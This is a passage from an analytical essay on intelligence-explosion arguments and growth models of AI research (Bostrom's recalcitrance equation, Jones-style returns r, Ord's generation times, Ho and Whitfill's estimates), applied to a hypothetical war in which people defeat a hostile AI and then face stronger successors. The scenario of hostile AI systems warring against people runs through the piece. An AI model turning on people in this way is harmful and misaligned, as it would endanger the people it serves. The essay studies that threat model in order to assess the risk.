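Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem includes worlds with no patterns, unlike ours. He used coin tosses to illustrate generality. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits one particular coin. A rule that estimates the chance from past tosses soon does about as well on that coin, and it also works on coins with other biases. A person can also notice other patterns, such as a coin that alternates between heads and tails. Each method is more general than the last, though none is good at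 everything, and there is no obvious reason to think that human intelligence is as general as intelligence can get.

Yudkowsky's main example on civilisation was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what generations of human players had worked out and taught each other. He asked why, if a program can do without the accumulated culture of Go, one could not also do without the accumulated culture of reasoning.

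Vinding warns against reading too much into such feats. The hardware and algorithms behind them took decades to develop, and AlphaZero, a later version of the program, won 28 of its 100 games against a leading chess program and drew the other 72. Go also suits machine learning unusually well, because its rules are exact, a computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is never in doubt. Some AI research is similar, such as making a given piece of code run faster, but choosing a research direction that will prove useful in two years is not.

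Chollet's conclusion fails for a simpler reason, which is that it follows from his premises only if the AI is a single mind working alone. A company that runs a million copies of an AI researcher gives them its code, its chips and the whole scientific literature. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call the ability to solve problems with the help of technology "techne", and distinguish it from an individual's cognitive capacity. An explosion in techne would satisfy GovAI. Chollet's claim that progress is linear would still count against such an explosion. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially, but choosing between scientific discoveries and economic output as the measure of progress raises the same problem with scales.

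Chollet's view of civilisation, if right, gives some support to the claim that victory would settle nothing. If the power to build AI lies in shared knowledge, tools and factories, destroying a generation of hostile AI would leave most of that power intact, as the Persistence premise requires. But a war that badly damaged civilisation would delay the successor AI.

Chollet has since changed at least his vocabulary. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, he said that "a human is generally intelligent" and can work out an unfamiliar game on the fly. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He now treats intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, which people can measure, and he helped to create the ARC-AGI tests to do so. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he claimed that large-scale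 training on existing data, using the methods of that time, had stopped producing gains in true generalisation. In 2017 he may have meant only that no mind is good at every possible problem. But if some systems learn new skills more efficiently than others, a machine could in principle learn more efficiently than people, and his case against an explosion then rests mainly on his claim about civilisation.

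### Many small innovations or a few deep ones

The economist Robin Hanson agreed with part of Chollet's picture but drew a different conclusion. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the subject for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought the world economy could speed up sharply again, as it had with farming and then industry, but he doubted that this would happen inside one project while the rest of the world stood still.

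Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, made in different places and then sold or copied. A useful mind needs a huge stock of detailed knowledge, which no clever design can replace. He imagined a company called UberTool that tells investors it will build tools for improving its own tools, keep the best ones to itself, and emerge only when it is ready to take over the world. Investors should be suspicious, because when tools improve each other the gains usually run out quickly, and a closed company misses what it could have learned from everyone else.

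Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more. People and chimpanzees have similar brains and share most of their genes, yet only people have been to the Moon. He argued that a fairly small number of evolutionary changes had made people far more capable. Human intelligence could not speed up evolution's search for further improvements, but an AI that understood its own design could use its intelligence to improve itself faster. One project might then get far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone could copy it. The comparison with chimpanzees can also support Hanson's view, since people's advantage may have been the ability to pass on what they learned.

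So far each man looks partly right. Language models need vast amounts of human writing and hardware, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a brilliant program in a basement. But one general method, training large networks, has worked for tasks as different as programming and conversation, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Companies have also begun to look a little like UberTool. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic also sells its models.

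The two views have opposite effects on the war argument. If Hanson is right, defenders share in most advances, which weakens the Response gap premise, but no single victory would remove the source of new AI. If Yudkowsky is right, defeating the leading project might remove a lead that no other project has, but people would be less likely to win.

Vinding takes the economic view further, arguing that minds have never improved technology by themselves, because every new tool is made by people using a vast collection of existing tools. He borrows an example from the technologist Ramez Naam. Intel has used its faster processors to help design the next ones for decades, yet its growth has slowed as it got bigger. Vinding adds that if there were suddenly a million times more programmers, hardware and energy would become the limits. On this view, asking whether intelligence can explode is much the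 same as asking whether the whole economy can.

He also asks what would happen if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Much of this machinery already reaches 15 to 40% of its maximum physical efficiency, so its efficiency could double a couple of times at most.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky calls the inference from familiar loops "precedented, therefore harmless". A nuclear bomb is also a feedback loop, in which each round of neutrons releases more, and the existence of slower loops is little evidence of how fast that one runs. People did much of the work in each round of Intel's loop, which is the same limit GovAI sees in earlier loops. Vinding's argument works better against claims about what AI could do in the physical world than against the explosion itself. An AI system could get much better at using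 existing chips without any change to power stations, and a hostile one could do a lot of damage with machinery people have already built.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, is a current version of the tools argument. In "weak recursion" a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In "strong recursion" the technology plans and builds its successor autonomously, and the author sees almost no evidence of this at AI companies. The distinction helps determine who is in control, but not how fast progress will be. The author accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress than any so far. If so, the Compounding premise could hold while people still gave the orders, and Willingness would depend on people as well.

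Naam previously argued by analogy, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he makes an estimate from current data. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### How much evidence acceleration needs

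In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that the idea of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that self-improving machines will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude ahead of people. Growth of that kind seldom lasts, so he gives the claim a low probability at the outset. Its defenders therefore need more than an argument that such growth is possible; they need strong evidence that it will happen.

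His best example is human population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a famous 1960 model, a curve fitted to the accelerating growth reached an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion. A curve that fits past growth very well can still be useless for predicting where the growth will stop.

Thorstad thinks growth in AI will slow because ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and resources and physical laws set limits. He then examines how defenders of the intelligence explosion argue against this. Chalmers relied on Turing, who worked when the field was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom gave more detail, including a model with explicit numbers.

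The model starts from Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty. Let I be the system's intelligence, equal to 1 at the start. If the system supplies effort in proportion to I and the difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom assumed instead that the difficulty falls as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. If people supply a constant effort of 1 alongside the system's own effort of I, then

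dI/dt = A·I·(1 + I)

In the figures Thorstad quotes from Bostrom, A is set to 0.0385 a month, so human effort alone would double I every 18 months. Once the system helps, I doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand shortly before the end of month 18 and then goes to infinity.

The argument depends on intelligence becoming easier to improve, a claim Bostrom supported with the history of computing. He supposed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort had risen enormously. He also denies that more hardware means proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad notes that in chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains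 in players' ratings.

The point about ratings is weaker than it looks, because the same progress can be linear as a chess rating and exponential as odds of winning. Equal steps in rating multiply the odds by the same factor. A player whose chance of beating someone rises from 50% to 73%, and then to 88%, has taken two equal steps, while the odds have gone from 1 to about 2.7 and then to about 7.3. Neither number measures the player's value as a researcher. Bostrom's doublings have the same problem, since he doesn't have a scale for I either.

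Thorstad argues persuasively against Good's "unquestionably" and against extending any curve to infinity. But he also writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and his argument doesn't establish that. If the hypothesis's defenders haven't proved their case, that is a reason to withhold confidence in it. A general who had just won a war against AI would want to know whether the chance of a stronger successor within the year was 1% or 20%, and the defenders' lack of proof is compatible with either. Direct evidence on AI research can also move the probability far from Thorstad's starting point. The hypothesis he attacks also requires much more growth than the war argument does.

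### How high the ceiling has to be

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than humans. An explosion might start but stop far below that level, perhaps because the best possible software is only moderately better than what companies already have. The MIRI reply calls this objection "bounded, therefore harmless". Intelligence could have a limit and still be dangerous, just as a supernova has a finite temperature but is too hot for a fireproof suit to help.

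A finite limit could be harmless, though, if it were low enough. The war argument depends on where the limit falls in relation to human strength. Suppose people would have a 73% chance of defeating the first hostile generation, and each later generation divides their odds by 2.7. If human defences stay as they are, the chance falls to 50% against the next generation, then to 27%, then to 12%. A ceiling three steps above the first opponent would therefore turn a probable victory into a probable defeat. The machine would not need to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. GovAI's definition of an explosion, with years of progress in months, might cover all three steps.

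The ceiling could also be so low that people would keep winning. Each war might be terrible, and another might follow, but there would be much less reason to claim that the winners had beaten only the weakest opponent they would ever face. If the ceiling is very high and AI approaches it very fast, the result is Bostrom's fast takeoff, in which people may never win a first war.

Wherever the ceiling is, reaching it would also give the winners time to catch up. While AI is still improving quickly, a defence that takes two years to build may be out of date when it is finished. Once progress stops, the next hostile system is no stronger than the last, and people can study it, copy whatever is useful and build defences that keep working. They would have to survive until then and recognise that progress had stopped, not just paused.

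## When successive gains speed up and when they fade

How quickly AI approaches its ceiling depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. The best-known equation for this comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O, or *optimization power*, is the effort that goes into improving the system. R, or *recalcitrance*, is how hard the system is to improve.

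A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, calls the equation "true by definition". R counts as high if a lot of effort produces little progress and low if it produces a lot, so no observation could contradict the equation. It can't be used to predict anything until somebody specifies how O and R change as the system improves. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adds that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities and never defines intelligence in a way that can be measured.

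The predicted outcome depends on the assumptions about R. In Bostrom's worked example, the system's own effort rises in line with its intelligence, so I grows exponentially if R stays constant and goes to infinity if R falls as I rises. Benthall adds the case in which R also rises in line with I. Once the system supplies most of the effort, doubling its intelligence doubles both the effort and the difficulty, so I goes up by the same amount each month and every doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

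Benthall also writes that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of R rising with intelligence, which isn't quite fair. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected several other ways of increasing intelligence, such as better diet and public health, to get harder after the easy gains. He thought AI would probably be different, partly because one last insight might make a lot of earlier work suddenly useful.

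O needs just as much care, because a real feedback loop can be too weak to notice. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. Google's staff use search, so they would finish their next improvement slightly sooner. But if they spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save only 0.05% of their time. The loop becomes strong only when the system being improved does most of the work of improving itself.

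### A research workforce made of software

Economists use a more definite model, in which the software level S replaces intelligence and research labour L replaces effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. The central equation is:

growth rate of S = δ · L^λ · S^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which S rises in a month or a year, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of S halves the same researchers' rate of progress.

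Extra effort can do surprisingly little. *Superintelligence 6* mentions government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s while the trends in several measures of the technology's performance hardly changed. This is only one example, judged by eye from graphs, but it is a reason not to assume λ is close to 1.

While people do all the research, progress by a workforce of fixed size keeps slowing if β is above zero. Steady growth in L can offset this slowdown, and the growth rate of S then settles at λ/β times that of L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. At r = 1.5, a research workforce growing by 10% a year sustains growth of about 15% a year in S.

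This lets researchers measure r without estimating λ and β separately. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) express r as the number of times output doubles when the total effort so far doubles. They use total effort because technology builds on past work, and doubling the staff overnight doesn't double what a field already knows.

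Now suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or can run better ones that are just as useful as twice the number. L therefore rises in proportion to S, and S can take its place in the equation:

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress speeds up. If r = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, S still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

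The same condition appears in other papers under different symbols. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write φ for 1 − β, so their condition is φ + λ > 1, provided that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold research back. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which equals φ + λ but differs from the returns to research effort. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, the returns to research effort are 1.5, while φ + λ and Ord's r are both about 1.33. All three measures cross 1 at the same point, so they agree about whether progress speeds up.

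Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion", because it measures how much AI labour the chips can supply. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that would bring greater gains.

### Six months for the first doubling

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. At r = 1.5, β is 2/3. After that doubling there are twice as many AI researchers, but each makes only 63% as much progress as before because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Together they progress 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 times as fast, so the second doubling takes 4.8 months. At r = 0.7 each researcher makes only 37% as much progress, so even with twice as many of them, total progress is slower than before.

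| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Growth in S after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | about 190-fold |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | about 8-fold |

If people had just won a war against AI and needed five months to build a defence against each doubling, they would finish with a month to spare every time at r = 1, and their margin would keep growing at r = 0.7. At r = 1.5, they would be about a week late for the second doubling and two months late for the fourth. Davidson and colleagues put r for software at around 1, possibly slightly higher, so the evidence doesn't clearly rule out any of the three cases.

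At r = 1.5 each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes a finite time, 6/(1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. In the equation, S reaches infinity at that point. The timing also depends on λ. With λ = 0.5 and r still 1.5, the doublings shorten more gradually and the total is about 55 months.

Speed at the start matters separately from acceleration, and Davidson and colleagues treat the two as different questions. Suppose automation speeds up research so much that the first doubling takes only half a month, but r is 0.7. S grows about 46-fold in the first six months, while in the r = 1.5 example it only doubles. The accelerating process doesn't catch up until just after month 26. Ord makes a similar point about a constant speedup. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

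The Compounding premise requires progress to speed up, but people who had just won a war against AI could be in serious trouble even if progress were slowing. If it started fast enough, it might still produce several stronger generations of AI before it faded. The winners would have more reason to hope in that case, though, because holding out would get easier with time.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

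Ord isn't sure that anybody working on these models believes the infinity will happen. In the r = 1.5 example, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Once S has doubled 18 times, to about 260,000 times its starting level, the next doubling would take less than three days. Training a large model today takes weeks or months. Something the equation leaves out would have to slow the process down long before month 29.

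Ord, like Solomonoff, reads the infinity as a sign of where the equations stop working. Because most of the increase comes near the end, an equation that fails a few months before its infinity could still correctly predict a very large rise in S. The infinity isn't evidence that progress will go that far, and it doesn't show that the earlier acceleration is unreal.

The simplest way for the model to fail is for r to fall as S rises. λ and β don't have to be constants, and Davidson and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 eventually in any field, for example when a technology approaches a physical limit. Acceleration is then the early part of an S-shaped curve. They illustrate acceleration with the human population, whose doublings from about 400 million onwards took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and also invented better ways to grow it. Thorstad used the same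 example as a warning because the acceleration didn't last.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research could go through a "growth spurt" of this kind. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers are good at improving only the second. If they cut the computing power that step needs by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so S rises about 1.8-fold. If they cut it to zero, S would only double. Gains from improving the second step would therefore be large at first, but further improvements would hardly matter. Some parts also have low limits of their own, since a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve at most twofold.

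Benthall uses one skill, prediction, to try to show that the difficulty of further gains must become prohibitive. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations can't become more than perfectly accurate, or faster than its hardware allows. It needs data to choose better starting assumptions intelligently, and it can't get new data just by rewriting itself. He concludes that self-modification alone won't produce an intelligence explosion.

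The limits are real, but the argument doesn't show how close any system is to them. A program that wastes 99.9% of its computing power has about ten doublings of efficiency left, which might be enough for a war. AI systems doing research inside a company can run experiments and collect data as well as rewrite themselves.

A fall in r also doesn't undo the earlier gains. Suppose r is 1.5 for the first four doublings and then drops to 0.7. The next three doublings take about 3.1, 4.2 and 5.6 months, so S has grown 128-fold after some 30 months, compared with 32-fold at a constant r of 1. The temporary acceleration brought the later generations forward by about a year.

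### Faster than exponential, without an infinity

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In accelerating growth, the doublings get shorter. In a *finite-time singularity*, as in the r = 1.5 example, they shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in this way. They call accelerating growth a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it needs no growth in outside inputs, which is the threshold GovAI describes.

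In the research model with constant exponents, acceleration always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result comes from the form of the equation and doesn't hold for all feedback loops. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn from one another. A then grows at a rate proportional to A·log(A). It eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

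Suppose the nth doubling takes 6/n months, so that the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so the process never reaches infinity in a finite time. Yet it completes 30 doublings in its first two years, a billionfold increase, while the r = 1.5 example completes fewer than eight. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor test of its danger, because a process without one can be far ahead of a process with one for the whole period anybody has to plan for.

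Whether growth accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. But if A goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. Researchers can therefore disagree about which of those two scales is right and still agree about whether there is a singularity.

The agreement breaks down when one of the scales has a maximum. Ord's example is a system's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity without any paradox if the system's reliability rises to 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon is similar. Even a real singularity, with the horizon reaching infinity, would mean only that a model completes the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly, however long they are. The model might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or at inventing something new.

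### How long one trip round the loop takes

In the equations so far, S rises smoothly, as if every small discovery immediately improved the AI researchers. In practice, a company has to make a change, test it and often train a new model before the AI researchers get better. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI research the steps can last months. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*.

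Suppose that in the r = 1.5 example, the AI researchers benefit from their discoveries only once every six months, when a new model replaces them. If research starts at the same speed as in the smooth version, S rises by a factor of about 1.7 in the first six months, then by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 in the next three six-month periods. After two years, S is about 14 times its original level, compared with 190 times in the smooth version. By month 30, when the smooth version has gone to infinity, S has risen about 41-fold. Growth is still faster than exponential because the factors keep increasing, but S cannot reach infinity in a finite number of six-month steps.

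Ord proves a general version of this. Let T_n be the length of the nth step and ΔA_n the gain it brings. There is a singularity only if two things are true:

- The step lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite total, so that endlessly many steps fit into a finite time.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … have no finite total.

A singularity requires both conditions. If every step takes at least a week, there is no singularity, however large the gains are. Even tiny gains, each smaller than the last, produce one if they add up without limit and the steps shorten fast enough.

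Doubling times can hide this. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply S by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average time per doubling falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and then 0.75. Anyone who added up that series would expect S to become infinite within 12 months, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 12. But the four generations take 24 months, and the fifth takes another six.

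For the war argument, generation time is often the more useful number, because it determines how long the winners have before a new opponent can appear. It also affects how well fighting the last opponent prepares them for the next. After a doubling in six months, the next system may resemble the one they defeated, but after a 256-fold increase in the same time, their experience might be nearly useless. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power.

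He thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better training method takes months. An AI agent can take only seconds to redesign its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI researcher good, so redesigning it would probably stop producing improvements if the model stayed the same.

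Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases if each generation improves on the last by the same percentage and generation times can't fall below some minimum. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the generations, then becomes exponential again at a much faster pace once they reach the minimum. Finally, it levels off near a ceiling.

The second exponential phase could be the worst time to have just won a war. Suppose generations shorten from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, and then stay at 1.5. Progress has stopped accelerating, but eight new generations arrive each year. If each doubles S, S grows 256-fold in a year, compared with twofold when a generation took 12 months.

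Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. A short-term measurement of r isn't enough to predict how far an explosion will go, because the relationship between S and its growth rate can change later. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, the measure would be finite at every date, even though its growth might look like the approach to a singularity. A value of r above 1 is evidence, but not proof, that acceleration will continue.

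The measurements are also noisy, which is a serious problem near the borderline. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, S becomes infinite after about eight years if r = 1.1, but never does if r = 0.9. After two years, however, S has grown about 22-fold with r = 1.1 and about 12-fold with r = 0.9. Either way, people preparing for another war within those two years would have to plan for a much stronger opponent.

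## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Most of the doubt about r comes from evidence on older industries. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared research spending with the resulting progress in fields such as computer chips, agriculture and medicine. The GovAI paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that these fields have needed substantially more research labour over time to keep progressing at the same rate, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

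The finding that β is above zero means that the same researchers make slower progress as their field advances. This stops an intelligence explosion only if β is at least as large as λ, so the finding alone does not refute the explosion, although people sometimes treat it as a refutation. Suppose a field's output doubles every two years while the research effort behind it doubles every ten. Ideas are getting harder to find, since the field needs twice the effort each decade to keep up its pace, yet r is 5. If output took forty years to double with the same growth in effort, r would be 0.25.

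Unlike better wheat, which doesn't add to the number of plant breeders, better AI software can add to the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this growth in the workforce separately. They write that, with the number of researchers fixed, progress doesn't accelerate by itself in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025) found the same, so AI seems to follow the pattern that Bloom and his co-authors found. The Compounding premise depends on whether a workforce that grows along with the software can overcome that pattern.

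The older figures don't transfer directly to this question, because Bloom and his co-authors measured effort in dollars, which buy laboratories and machines as well as people's time. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed and only labour grows. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only one input increases.

### Counting papers

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision (recognising what is in an image), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models.

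Ho and Whitfill needed a measure of research effort and a measure of results. They measured effort by counting the papers published each year, using OpenAlex, a public database. They counted a paper as language model research if OpenAlex listed it under both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors, but Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers, partly because more productive researchers publish more of them.

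To measure results, Ho and Whitfill used existing estimates of how quickly S rises. These estimates treat all software from a given year as equally good, an assumption they call dubious.

The estimates of progress gave the researchers only an average growth rate for each area, with no figures for individual years, which is too little to fit a curve to. They therefore used a statistical method that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho set out in 2024. It starts with a wide spread of possible values for λ and β, centred on ordinary exponential growth, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the data. Computer chess would allow a better test, because chess programs have ratings that show their progress over time.

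The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. These are somewhat more favourable to an explosion than the earlier estimate by Forethought's Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who put r for software at around 1 or slightly above. But the 90% intervals are very wide. Each has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. Chan and colleagues give them as 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7, and 1.07 to 3.2. The last must be for language models, since Ho and Whitfill report that the whole interval for language models is above 1.

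At r = 0.38, with λ set to 1, each doubling of S would take about three times as long as the one before, and progress would soon be imperceptible. At r = 3.2, each doubling would take about 62% as long as the one before. The first two intervals include values on both sides of 1, so progress in those areas could fade or accelerate. The language-model interval is entirely above 1, which implies acceleration, but its lower end is so close to 1 that a small error in the data or method would be enough to make fading progress possible.

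### Dividing growth rates at OpenAI

Many people who build AI models never publish papers, so Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at one company, OpenAI. They used its spending on computing power and its staff numbers from late 2022, when it released ChatGPT, to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They assumed that the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year over the same period.

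Ho and Whitfill combined compute and staff into one measure of effort, weighting each by its share of spending. They reasoned that in a competitive market, a company's spending on an input reflects how much that input contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute 59% of the total. A more careful calculation, which counts only research staff and includes their shares in the company, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%.

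The logarithmic growth rates are 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If the weights on compute and staff add up to one, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

The estimate of 0.96 is below the threshold and about half the central estimate that the same researchers got for language models by counting papers, which was above it. The weights make little difference, since any compute share between 59% and 75% gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. The rate of software progress matters much more. If efficiency had doubled every 4.5 months instead of tripling every year, r would be about 1.6. The gap between the two methods is a reason to distrust either of them on its own, so the 0.96 estimate is not enough to conclude that an explosion would fizzle.

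### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-count estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate once AI systems did all the research. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β), or S^0.39. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
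2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, S has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. They round this up to nine.
3. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent estimates of how fast software improvements raise training efficiency.
4. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then S would be 512 times its starting level, and the ninth doubling would have taken about 15 days. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

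The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on several assumptions:

- AI systems do all the research from the first day, and the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to S. If S measures the efficiency of running models, this is true by definition. But the estimates use training efficiency, so the calculation also needs a more capable system to count as proportionately more researchers. Chan and colleagues call this step "potentially questionable".
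- Progress starts at today's pace. This may be too cautious, since a company that had just finished automating its research would probably have far more researchers than before.
- λ and β keep the same values while S rises 512-fold.
- The average of three areas of AI describes AI research as a whole, and the central estimates are correct.
- No shortage of computing power or data slows the research, and every improvement reaches the AI researchers immediately, even though large training runs can take three months or more.

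The estimate of λ = 1.40 has received too little scrutiny. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would probably duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data. They hope the ratio r is still about right even if the separate exponents are not.

That hope doesn't rescue the 17 months, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. Halve both exponents and r stays at 1.39, but the difference falls from 0.39 to about 0.2. The tenfold acceleration then takes 32 months. Here is how long it takes for other values of r, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months:

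| r | Time to a tenfold pace if λ = 1.4 | If λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (bottom of the language-model interval) | about 5½ years | about 11 years |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate) | 27 months | 52 months |
| 1.39 (average used in the calculation) | 17 months | 32 months |
| 1.9 (highest central estimate) | 11 months | 20 months |
| 3.2 (top of the language-model interval) | 8 months | 14 months |

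If r is below 1, progress never reaches the tenfold pace. People who had just won a war against AI and planned around the 17-month figure might have eight months, or they might have more than a decade.

The starting pace matters as much as r, because if the first doubling takes twice as long, every time in the table doubles. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, and starting from that pace would turn 17 months into 34. They add that a fuller measure would include newer capabilities, which could make progress look faster.

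Ho and Whitfill's threefold annual growth implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months, also longer than 4.5 months. Software progress may have sped up since the years they studied. But if it was already doubling every 4.5 months in those years, their OpenAI calculation understates r. If it still doubles only every seven and a half months, the tenfold acceleration takes about 29 months instead of 17. The starting pace and r should come from the same account of recent progress.

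Growth in the first year is less sensitive to all this. With the inputs Chan and colleagues chose, S grows about 13-fold in 12 months. If it doubled every 4.5 months without accelerating, it would grow about sixfold. Most of the difference comes later, when the assumption of constant exponents is hardest to believe.

### Compute growing alongside the researchers

The most serious problem with the estimates is that computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from more research and how much needed bigger computers. Chan and colleagues conclude that this biases r upwards. If the supply of chips had stayed fixed, the same growth in research would probably have achieved less.

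Newer data will have the same weakness, because the growth hasn't stopped. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

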